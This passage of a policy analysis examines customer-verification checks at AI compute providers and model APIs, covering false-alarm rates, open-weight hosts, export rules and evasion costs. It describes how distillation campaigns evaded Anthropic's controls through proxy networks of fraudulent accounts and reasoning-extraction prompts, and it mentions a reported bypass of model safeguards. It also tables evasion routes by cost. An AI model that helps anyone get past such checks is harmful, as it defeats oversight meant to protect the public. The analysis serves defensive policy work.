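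Providers that belong to the scheme can cause the same problem if they check badly. Suppose each provider has a 5% chance of accepting a particular front company, and providers make mistakes independently. If the company applies to five providers, the chance that at least one accepts it is 23%. With 18 providers the chance is 60%, and with 37 it is 85%. Sharing records of refusals would lower these odds, since later providers would know that earlier ones had turned the company down.

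The size of a frontier training run protects the compute check. A careless seller is useful to the customer only if it has enough chips, and Egan and Heim's 60-day example needs 48,000 H100s. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud Reviews* puts six companies in its top two quality tiers, 12 in the next and 19 in the lowest tier it recommends. Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* names six leaders among the specialist firms: CoreWeave, Crusoe, Core Scientific, Lambda, Nebius and Nscale. Neither list measures the largest cluster that a company could rent to one customer, but they suggest that at most tens of sellers could supply a large training run.

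A rough calculation supports this. If the whole rental market were only as large as what OpenAI and Anthropic used at the end of 2025, about 2.9 million H100-equivalents, the 125 unrated providers' 5% share would be about 147,000. That would be enough for three of Egan and Heim's training runs, but divided evenly it would be fewer than 1,200 chips per provider. The real market is larger and the providers differ in size, but even if the market were five times as large, the average would be below 6,000.

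This protection disappears if governments want to check smaller customers. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule applies to data centres that provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s, which an average unrated provider in the example above could exceed. A government that wants to check customers at this limit therefore has to cover far more providers than one that sets the limit at 48,000 chips.

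The rule is a response to the weakest-provider problem. BIS (2026) described its purpose as preventing customers from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Heim and colleagues wanted many countries to adopt their scheme, to keep customers from moving abroad in this way. That will be difficult, because Alibaba and Tencent, which they count among the largest compute providers, seem very unlikely to join a scheme designed partly to keep computing power from Chinese laboratories.

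### Open-weight models and their many hosts

A few developers control access to the most capable models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 the top four models on a widely used index of AI ability were closed and the next four were open-weight. If every closed-model developer checked its customers perfectly, anyone who failed the check would have to use a less capable open-weight model.

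That person would be set back by months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the scores of the best open-weight models. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

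These lags change from week to week. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grows daily until a better open-weight model appears. The lag also depends on the task. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag in hacking, where a check on users seems most valuable. The top open-weight model in that comparison was GLM-5.3, one of the models the attacker in the South Korean case used.

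So a perfect check at every closed-model developer would keep a new capability away from determined users for between three and seven months. The delay may be longer for capabilities that developers never offer to the general public, since Raschka compared open-weight models only with closed ones that anybody could use. A few months can be valuable if software companies use them to fix the flaws that the new models find, but the check would have to provide that delay again for each new model.

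Checking the customers of open-weight models would involve many hosting companies. The reseller OpenRouter gives its users one account for models on many companies' machines. Its page for Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, lists 19 providers. According to the page, requests switch automatically to another provider when one fails, which shows how interchangeable the hosts are. Users can also choose or exclude particular hosts. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* compares 11 hosts of the same model, including Amazon, Databricks, Nebius and Together AI.

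If OpenRouter verified its users, one check would cover everyone who reached those 19 hosts through it. But a user who failed could still open an account directly with a host that didn't verify its customers. The hosts all sell the same model, so even the smallest can give a dangerous customer everything they need, which is not true of the smallest providers of training clusters.

Open-weight models are also widely used, so this gap is not marginal. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026, measured by tokens, were open-weight, and that seven of those eight came from China. OpenRouter probably attracts people who like to compare models, so open-weight models' share of use among all AI users may well be lower.

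A customer can avoid the hosts by renting chips and running the model privately. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, at four bits each, take up 1.4 trillion bytes, which would fit in the memory of 18 H100s. To leave some memory free for running the model, a customer might rent three servers with eight chips each, which would cost $48 an hour at $2 per chip-hour. Nearly any of the 209 providers could supply those 24 chips, which are far fewer than the 750 in the US rule or the 48,000 in Egan and Heim's example. Weaker models can run on even fewer chips. In Mozilla's comparison, the best model that runs on a single server scores ten points below the top of the index, and the best that runs on a single chip scores 23 points below.

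An API check on open-weight models would therefore need the cooperation of nearly every host and nearly every company that rents out chips. It would still miss people who own their hardware. Ansari, drawing on earlier work on open-weight models, similarly warns that a scheme built around the largest cloud companies would leave the use of these models ungoverned.

### When one company runs both checkpoints

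Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the three largest cloud companies, and Epoch AI thinks they are almost certainly the three largest in AI. All three rent out chips and sell access to both closed and open-weight models. Amazon, for example, supplies much of Anthropic's computing power, hosts Kimi K3 and publishes Ergo. Smaller companies also combine the two businesses. Nebius rents out chips and hosts Kimi K3, while SpaceX develops its own models and now rents spare capacity to Anthropic and Google.

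Governments could therefore start both checks with the same few companies. Each company could verify a customer once, use the result for both services, and notice patterns that neither business would see alone. Suppose a cloud company refuses someone access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, and the next day the same person rents 24 chips. The rental looks ordinary to the staff who handle chip rentals, but the two requests together might be reason to ask the customer about them. However, a company with both businesses risks losing two sales when it rejects a customer, which gives it more reason to overlook a problem.

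It is less clear who should verify a customer who reaches one company's model through another company's cloud. When a business uses Claude through Amazon, for example, Amazon holds the account and payment details, while Anthropic made the model and knows most about its dangers. The business may also have its own users.

A law that simply required "the model provider" to verify customers could apply to different companies depending on the commercial arrangement. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that a developer may lack operational control over the chips that run its model on someone else's cloud. Anthropic counts all the revenue from sales through other companies' clouds as its own, pays for the computing power and gives the cloud company a share. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only 20% of the revenue from sales through Microsoft and did not pay for the computing power, so Microsoft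 acted much more like the seller of the model.

Ansari's distinction between developer, deployer and user suggests a more practical rule, under which each company would verify its direct customers and require any that resell access to do the same. The company closest to the user would then make the check, because it has an account to inspect or close. Egan and Heim's rule about subletting chips is similar. It matters because Microsoft rents some chips from smaller cloud companies and passes them on to its own customers, so the chips' owner may know only that Microsoft is using them.

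Such a chain fails if one reseller neglects its duty, and unauthorised resellers would ignore that duty altogether. Developers can shorten the chain for their most sensitive models by restricting resale, as OpenAI does in Daybreak. This is manageable for a few partners but would be impractical for every application built on an ordinary model.

### A million customers or a few hundred

Even with every seller taking part, the API check must cover many more people than the compute check, which affects how often an alarm is correct. Ansari contrasts the customers of a training cluster, who are large, identifiable and committed to long jobs, with the huge numbers of small requests that model providers receive, often from programs rather than people.

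A hypothetical model provider has one million API customers, of whom 100 are malicious. Its screening system catches 95% of malicious customers and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag 95 malicious customers and 9,999 innocent ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts would belong to a malicious customer.

The system in this example is very good by most standards, and its alarms are nearly always wrong because malicious customers are so rare. Catching the last five would barely change that. Reducing false alarms helps much more:

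| Screening of one million customers | Malicious customers flagged | Innocent customers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screen, 1% false alarms | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| One screen, 0.1% false alarms | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| Two screens, each with 1% false alarms, that must agree | 90 | 100 | 47% |

The last row assumes that the two screens make unrelated mistakes. An identity check and a check on the content of requests might come fairly close, since they use different information. But both could still wrongly flag a security researcher with an unusual company structure.

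The harm from false alarms depends on what the provider does next. If it asks each flagged customer for an identity document, it spends about $20,000, at less than $2 per check, and most innocent customers lose a few minutes. If it closes the accounts, it cuts off nearly 10,000 innocent customers to stop 95 malicious ones, which would be hard to defend, especially where customers cannot appeal.

A compute provider or government with a few hundred large customers doesn't need to rely on a screen, because it can investigate each customer in some depth. If there are 300 customers and an investigator spends a 40-hour week on each, tracing its owners, asking about its plans and perhaps visiting its offices, the total is 12,000 hours. That is not much more than the roughly 10,100 hours it would take to spend one hour on each flagged account in the API example.

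This advantage also depends on a high threshold. At 10^26 operations, a few hundred customers is a generous estimate for the near future, since Heim and Egan counted fewer than a dozen in 2023. Nobody has published a count of customers renting 750 chips or more. If there were 3,000, spending a week on each would take 120,000 hours, or more than 60 people working full-time for a year. Officials would probably have to screen those customers first, and would then face false alarms too.

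## How each check is evaded and what evasion costs

A customer who expects to fail an identity check can apply under another name, buy through somebody else, or find a seller that doesn't check. These methods are fairly easy for someone who wants a few dollars' worth of queries and much harder for someone who wants to rent 48,000 chips, although a customer that large can also afford lawyers and front companies.

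### Borrowed names and stolen accounts

The best way to get past a document and selfie check is to have a willing person with a genuine passport take it. The provider correctly confirms the document and the face, and then somebody else uses the account. A small offender needs only one such person, but that person can tell investigators who asked for the favour.

Account linking makes this more expensive at scale, because every extra account needs another person. Providers can also look for accounts that share a payment card or send similar requests at the same time. But linking needs at least two accounts to compare, so it can't catch the first account.

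A thief who steals a verified account or its API key avoids the identity check. The account's owner may notice an unexpected bill, and the provider may notice a sudden change in how the account is used, but neither is likely if the theft is small. The UK institute's test attack cost $168, which would be hard to notice on a large company's monthly bill.

Other customers will switch to an open-weight model and accept a lag of three to seven months. No developer can prevent this by checking its own customers more strictly.

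### The distillation campaigns against Claude

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic alleges that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, evaded its controls with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The companies allegedly collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and used them to improve their own models. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the three could not have signed up openly.

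| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | How Anthropic identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
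| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request metadata, technical infrastructure, and timing that fitted its published product plans |

The companies reached Claude through commercial proxy services that resell access. These services spread traffic across many accounts with Anthropic and with cloud companies that offer Claude, and replaced any account that Anthropic banned. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

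Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account on average, which a busy programmer could reach alone. Anthropic counted only hundreds of Moonshot accounts, so those must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each.

Each request also looked innocent on its own. In Anthropic's example, the user tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. That prompt became suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their requests. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which is useful for training a reasoning model.

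Anthropic found the campaigns by linking accounts and spotting unusual patterns of use, not by checking documents. It caught MiniMax before the company had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic doesn't claim to have caught the other two while their campaigns were still running.

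This account comes from Anthropic, which competes with the three companies and supports export controls on China. Its report includes no logs that an outsider could check. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Anthropic acknowledges that distillation is a normal technique, but it objects to the disguised access and broken terms of service.

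Anthropic responded with better detectors, including one that spots attempts to extract Claude's reasoning and another that spots coordinated accounts. It tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which the fraudsters had exploited most. It was also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for ordinary customers.

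Verifying every customer would have made these campaigns more expensive. Under a strict rule of one account per person, 24,000 accounts would need 24,000 people. If each borrowed identity cost $50, which is only a guess, the total would be $1.2 million, plus replacements for banned accounts. A proxy service could save money by registering a few companies and sending all its traffic through them, but the heavy traffic would make those accounts easier to notice.

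### What the audit of unofficial resellers found

Ordinary customers use unofficial resellers too. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call "shadow APIs", services that sell access to well-known models in places the developers don't serve, without disclosing how they get it. They began with papers from two 2024 conferences, where 21 of the 92 projects that used language-model APIs relied on at least one shadow API. By following the web addresses in published code, they found 17 such services, used in 187 papers.

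The sellers are harder to identify than most of their customers would be if they used an official provider. Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one service had a valid company registration. Four of the services had closed by the time the paper was finished.

Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested whether three of the services supplied the models they advertised. They bought access to eight models from each service. Their main method, fingerprinting, compares a model's answers to a fixed set of questions with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 tests, the answers most resembled those of a different model from the one advertised. In another three, the model seemed to be the right one, but its answers were unusually far from the official version's.

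Errors in the method can't explain this result. When Zhang and colleagues tested fingerprinting on models whose identity they knew, it wrongly failed 3% of the correctly labeled ones, so 24 honest sellers would produce fewer than one failure on average. Two services sold a "GPT-5" that looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, and one of them charged the full official price. Some mismatches were not downgrades, such as one service's "GPT-5-mini" that looked like the full GPT-5.

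A matching fingerprint didn't guarantee good answers either. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 84% on a set of medical exam questions when Zhang and colleagues queried it directly. Through the three services it scored about 37%, although its fingerprint matched each time. Zhang and colleagues suspect the services had tried to save money by reducing how long the model could reason.

The audit shows that people can easily buy what is sold as a frontier model without the developer learning who they are. It also shows that a company that buys answers for distillation this way might unknowingly train its model on the output of a much weaker model than the one advertised.

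The 45.83% figure is not the share of resellers that cheat. All three services failed at least two tests, and Zhang and colleagues chose them partly for their popularity among researchers, so they may not represent the market. The audit also doesn't show how the services got access to genuine models or whether any customers meant harm. For an API check, the 13 tests with a matching fingerprint are more worrying than the failures, because a reseller that substitutes a weak model isn't giving customers access to a powerful one.

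A developer can forbid resale and watch for accounts whose requests seem to come from many unrelated people. It could also send a request through a reseller and search its own records for that request to identify the account the reseller used. But this would find only one account at a time in a network of 20,000.

### Renting restricted chips abroad

Renting restricted chips in other countries, the best-documented way around US compute controls, was mostly legal for a long time. These cases show how a customer can distance itself from a sensitive purchase, but most of the customers were not evading a mandatory identity check.

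The largest known case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplied computing power in South-East Asia. Reuters reviewed records of 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. The records list $13.3 billion in contracts for restricted Nvidia hardware, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. Some of the biggest contracts were with Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, including a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

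That is about $3.5 million per system, which suggests full racks of 72 chips. If so, the order covered nearly 32,000 chips, each more than twice as fast as an H100. That many chips would be more than enough for a 60-day run of 10^26 operations, so a customer of this size would have exceeded Egan and Heim's threshold. The records don't show who used the computing power, what they used it for, or that any chips reached China.

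The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* reports that Alibaba dealt with Megaspeed through a Singaporean shell company, controlled by a Cayman Islands company that Alibaba ultimately owned. It adds that companies buying chips in the region rarely name their Chinese clients.

Even so, public records showed signs of the arrangement. Cheong and Liang (2026) found in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* that Apex's registered address was in a building leased by Alibaba and its shopping subsidiary Lazada. In June 2024, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary pledged equipment to Apex as security, and the pledge was still active in November 2026. An ownership check that included company registers would probably have led to Alibaba.

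But Megaspeed, the company best placed to make that check, was earning billions from the relationship. Ownership checks work when the provider wants to know who owns its customer, or fears a regulator who wants to know. Megaspeed denies breaking any laws. The US blacklisted Megaspeed and Apex on 23 November 2026 over possible diversion of chips, and Alibaba disputes the decision on Apex.

More than 29 months had passed since the pledge, enough time for fourteen consecutive 60-day training runs. The delay suggests that tracing ownership can take much longer than training a model. It isn't a fair measure of how quickly officials would act under a compulsory scheme, because most of this renting was legal.

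Other Chinese companies have rented openly or through less elaborate arrangements. The British company Nscale has about $3 billion in leasing deals with Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Tencent, according to a Financial Times report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). Tencent's deal gives it 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in Indonesia. Gardizy reported in *China's Nvidia Loophole* that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, also took advantage of rules that let Chinese companies use Nvidia's chips inside the United States.

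US officials have accused Moonshot of getting around controls on both models and chips. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy chief, said that it had distilled Anthropic's top model on a large scale and trained its own on GB300 chips in Thailand. *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 about the growing risks of renting compute in South-East Asia, says that Chinese companies commonly compromise by training models abroad, where the best chips are, and running the finished models at home, so a foreign provider sees only the training.

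The practical drawbacks of renting abroad include small allocations, delays over long distances, queues, and less freedom to customise the system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud*. The legal risk has also grown since November 2026, because a new US rule is based on where a customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. In the week the rule was announced, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. This is the clearest sign so far that a rule based on a customer's ownership can stop a large rental. Moonshot may still find another supplier. Earlier that month, Hess (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* that it was looking for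 chips in Europe.

### Buying the chips instead

A developer that can legally buy its own chips can avoid compute providers altogether, and its main obstacle is money. At an assumed $25,000 per H100, 48,000 chips would cost $1.2 billion before buildings and power, compared with about $140 million to rent them for 60 days at $2 an hour each. The buyer keeps the chips afterwards, so a large company may still prefer to buy them.

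Chinese companies also needed a way around export controls. For about a year, a foreign subsidiary could in principle buy what its parent could not. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* gives the example of a Chinese AI company's subsidiary in Malaysia. The Commerce Department closed this route in May 2026 with guidance that applies to any buyer headquartered in China. A seller can identify an openly owned subsidiary from a company register, but will have more trouble identifying one with local directors and a nominee owner.

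Smuggling is the other option. US prosecutors allege that a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro worked with a South-East Asian company and a changing group of brokers to divert restricted chips. Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro-tied execs used Thailand government entity to ship Nvidia AI GPUs* values the scheme at $2.5 billion. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) reports that officials suspect Alibaba was one of several final customers. If the allegations are true and the chips ended up in the same place, there were enough of them to matter for frontier training.

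Chip sellers could provide a second check by vetting their own customers. Nvidia told Wccftech that its operations, finance and compliance staff clear every cloud partner before it receives any products (*NVIDIA's Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China's ByteDance*). Yet Megaspeed won Nvidia's approval within four days of its creation in 2023 and became Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). A company that new has hardly any history to examine. Two Chinese companies installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder, according to the same report.

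Physical evidence can expose what the paperwork hides. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*, US officials noticed that Megaspeed had imported more chips than its known data centres seemed able to hold. Chips need buildings and electricity, so an inspector can count the chips or ask why some are missing. But officials have to do this before the chips are moved elsewhere, and comparing imports with data centre capacity is useless if a company conceals some of its sites.

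### Dividing the work

A customer who wants to stay below a compute threshold can rent from several providers. The easy way is to divide up separate jobs, running experiments with some providers and only the final run with another. No provider would then see the whole project, but the one with the final run would still see most of what matters.

Dividing the final run itself is harder, because the chips have to pool their corrections after every training step. For a model with 72 billion parameters, the corrections come to 144 billion bytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending them over an internet connection of one gigabit per second takes about 19 minutes, whereas a training step in a normal cluster takes around a second. Newer methods greatly reduce communication by letting each site take many steps alone and then send a compressed summary of its changes. However, the sites' copies of the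 model diverge between exchanges, which can make training less efficient.

Training runs over the internet have grown quickly. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens using machines on three continents. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so this run took about 6 × 10^22 operations. Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, followed in early 2026. Volunteers using their own or rented machines trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took nearly 5 × 10^23 operations.

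That is still about 1/200 of 10^26, a figure the largest frontier runs have probably passed. 230 H100s could do the same work in 60 days. A run of this size would have fallen far below Egan and Heim's threshold even in a single building, so nobody needed to scatter it to avoid their check. But Covenant-72B does show that strangers can train a fairly large model together without any one of them being a big customer.

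A well-funded laboratory would be more likely to connect a few large sites with fast private lines. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several of its own data centres, so distance alone doesn't rule this out. But ordering such lines between rival providers' buildings will attract attention. To stay within the lower limit in the US rule, equivalent to about 750 H100s per data centre, the laboratory would need 64 data centres to assemble 48,000 chips. Each data centre's records would show only a modest customer, so identifying the laboratory as a frontier developer would require combining them.

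### Sharing warnings between providers

Most of these methods depend on each seller seeing only its own part of the activity, so sharing information can help. In Anthropic's investigation, other companies had in some cases seen the same actors behave the same way on their platforms, which made Anthropic more confident about who the actors were. Anthropic now shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities.

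Providers gain most from sharing details that are hard to change. A banned customer can invent a new company name in an afternoon, but finding new owners, funding and technical infrastructure takes longer. The cryptographic name-matching that Egan and Heim suggested is limited because a customer that signs one contract through a Singaporean shell company and another through a Malaysian one won't produce a match unless both providers have recorded the same ultimate owner.

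Sharing also spreads mistakes. Most of the customers that a screening system flags are likely to be innocent, so if a provider sent competitors its whole list of flagged customers, thousands of innocent people could lose access everywhere. Sharing only confirmed cases and the evidence behind them would be safer, but confirmation may come too late to stop a short attack.

Willing sellers outside the arrangement remain a problem. An unofficial reseller won't report its own customers, and a Chinese model developer or a compute provider that depends on one Chinese client probably won't either.

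### Who pays more to evade

The costs below are judgements based on these cases, since no one has measured them directly.

| Route | Cost to a small actor | Cost to a state-backed laboratory | Trace left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed identity at a model provider | One willing person | Thousands of people, or a few conspicuous companies | Witnesses, shared payments, similar requests |
| Stolen account | Low, but access may end suddenly | Low, but too small for distillation | The owner's bill and a change in use |
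| Unofficial reseller | The price of the queries and the risk of a fake model | The same risk, with a whole training set at stake | The reseller's records, if it keeps any |
| Open-weight model | Three to seven months' lag | The same lag, which defeats the purpose of copying the frontier | None on private hardware |
| Front company or subsidiary that rents chips | Unnecessary | Intermediaries' fees, legal risk and possible loss of access | Company registers, contracts and large payments |
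| Several compute providers | Unnecessary | Slower training and more contracts | A partial record at each provider |
| Smuggled chips | Unnecessary | Brokers' fees, seizures and prosecutions | Shipping records and chips missing from inspections |

A small actor doesn't need to evade the compute check, because it doesn't apply to them. To get around the API check, they have to ask a friend for help or use a model a few months behind the newest ones. That may deter an impulsive offender, but probably not a patient one.

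Evading the compute check costs a state-backed laboratory more than evading the check on model queries. Even the assumed $1.2 million for 24,000 borrowed identities is less than 1% of the contract that Moonshot abandoned. Anthropic's opponents also replaced banned accounts immediately. If an intermediary added 10% to a $150 million compute rental, its fee would be $15 million. The laboratory would also have to trust that intermediary with a project that it can't hide by splitting it across 20,000 small accounts.

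Money matters less to such a customer than the risk of interruption. A laboratory that loses a cluster halfway through a run can save the partly trained model, but it cannot continue until it finds another cluster of the same size, which may take months. That delay is the main setback a compute check can impose on a state-backed laboratory, and it occurs only if someone traces the owner before the run is over.

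## What governments can compel at each checkpoint

Megaspeed could probably have found out who owned its biggest customers, but it had little legal reason to look. In 2026 the US government used its powers over exports at both checkpoints. In June it ordered Anthropic not to let foreigners use two of its models without a licence, an order that lasted 18 days. In November it began requiring licences for AI chips in data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and that rule is still in force.

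### The order to Anthropic

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department doesn't publish these letters. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), it has sent them fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often as a first step towards a public rule. This letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even if that person lived in the US or worked for Anthropic.

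According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, an American company reportedly prompted the order by telling senior officials that researchers had found a way past the models' safeguards. Without the safeguards, the models could find unknown flaws in software and write programs to exploit them. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and said that other companies' models had them too.

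Commerce relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when an item might reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some reason to worry about foreign intelligence services. But the regulation concerns particular countries, and Commerce had never before used these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner.

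Anthropic said it had no technical way to block only foreigners at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order didn't restrict.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter allowing "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5, and exempting Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The restriction on Fable 5 stayed in place. The same day, another AI developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. Officials got much the same result there without an order.

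Legion LegalTech, a company that had used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government to have the order cancelled, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its legal powers. Commerce then lifted the order on 30 June, which left little for the court to cancel. Courts often dismiss cases for that reason without deciding who was right.

### Why Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality

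A model provider can usually tell roughly where a user is from their internet address, but location doesn't reliably indicate nationality. The order applied to a French student in Boston but not to an American on holiday in Paris, so blocking all traffic from abroad would have left the student with access and cut off the American.

A passport check would come closer to identifying foreign persons, but Anthropic asks only some users for identity documents, so it had no record of most users' nationality. US export regulations also don't normally treat permanent residents or refugees as foreign persons, so a French citizen with a green card wouldn't usually count as one. If the order used that definition, Anthropic would have had to check immigration papers as well as passports.

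Business customers are harder still to verify, because the people querying the model are the customer's staff or users. Anthropic would have had to ask each business to sort these people by nationality and trust the answer. Legion LegalTech, for example, would have had to separate its Canadian staff from its American staff. A company that sells an application to the public might never have met its users.

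At less than $2 per ID check, verifying a million people would have cost under $2 million. The bigger obstacle was that Anthropic would have had to collect a million documents, deal with failed checks and get signed statements from its business customers while the order was already in force.

The exemptions of 26 June avoided this problem because they went to approved organisations and let all their staff, including foreigners, use the model. OpenAI vets enterprise customers for Daybreak in a similar way. Checking an organisation is much easier because officials only need to decide whether they trust it.

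With six months' notice, a provider could probably build a nationality check that worked for most honest users, though proxy services like those that allegedly got Chinese laboratories past Anthropic's existing ban could still resell access to foreigners. The June order shows that a government can have a hosted model switched off within a day, but can't quickly make the provider separate customers by a trait it has never recorded.

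### What counts as an export

The June order also depended on a new reading of the law. Mayer Brown cites opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which BIS, Commerce's export-control bureau, said that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no source code or controlled technology. Claude's users receive answers but not the weights, so on this view Anthropic exports nothing. In the June letter, Commerce instead treated API access as a "release", the legal term for disclosing controlled technology to a foreigner.

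Mayer Brown also points out that the letter didn't identify what Mythos and Fable were necessary for, although the law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use something else. If Commerce applied the same reasoning generally, an American company selling almost any AI service to foreigners might need a licence. Mayer Brown thinks a narrower reading is also possible, in which Commerce was concerned only with what these models could produce for hackers.

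Mayer Brown also suggests a more orderly method. BIS could identify which technical features make a model dangerous, then publish a temporary control on every model that has them. Developers would know the rule in advance and could build a customer check before they needed it.

The government took a different legal route for the November rule. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that under the 2009 opinion, supplying computing power through the cloud was not subject to export controls. BIS confirmed this in 2014, which is why a Chinese company could legally rent chips it wasn't allowed to buy. Wiley thinks the November rule narrows this position considerably without fully overturning it. Renting out computing power is still not an export in itself, but the rule controls the chips, which BIS has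 long regulated. Anyone who exports chips to a data centre, or passes them on abroad, needs a licence if they know the data centre will supply too much computing power to a restricted customer.

A data centre that already has its chips must also comply, because export law treats a change in how someone uses a controlled item as a kind of transfer, even if the item stays where it is. A Malaysian data centre that takes on a large Chinese customer therefore needs a licence. Morrison Foerster adds that this applies even if the data centre's operator had nothing to do with the original export.

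The November rule applies only when chips leave the US. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags* that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The rule therefore leaves out the chips that Egan and Heim thought a government could control most easily.

### Who needs a licence under the November rule

*US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that a US agency was mapping how Chinese companies legally rented chips overseas. The release of Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the practice. The rule that followed, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), took effect on 19 November. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Commerce used the 2018 Act to skip the usual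 advance period for public comment.

The restricted customers are companies headquartered in Macau or in one of the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Cuba, Iran and North Korea. The restriction depends on where the customer has its headquarters, so a data centre in Norway needs a licence to serve a Chinese company on a large scale but can serve a Norwegian company freely. BIS considers each licence application individually, so the rule doesn't ban the restricted business outright.

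A company needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use at the time of the transaction. In export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it if a company deliberately avoids finding out. A chip seller therefore can't protect itself by not asking whom a data centre will serve. But a seller that investigates properly and still believes a convincing lie may well have done nothing wrong.

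BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control from a listed country. This makes the November rule the closest thing to a compulsory compute check now in force in the US. Egan and Heim proposed that providers collect a fixed set of documents and report only high-risk customers. The November rule instead makes the company responsible for the result, so the company has to decide how much checking is enough.

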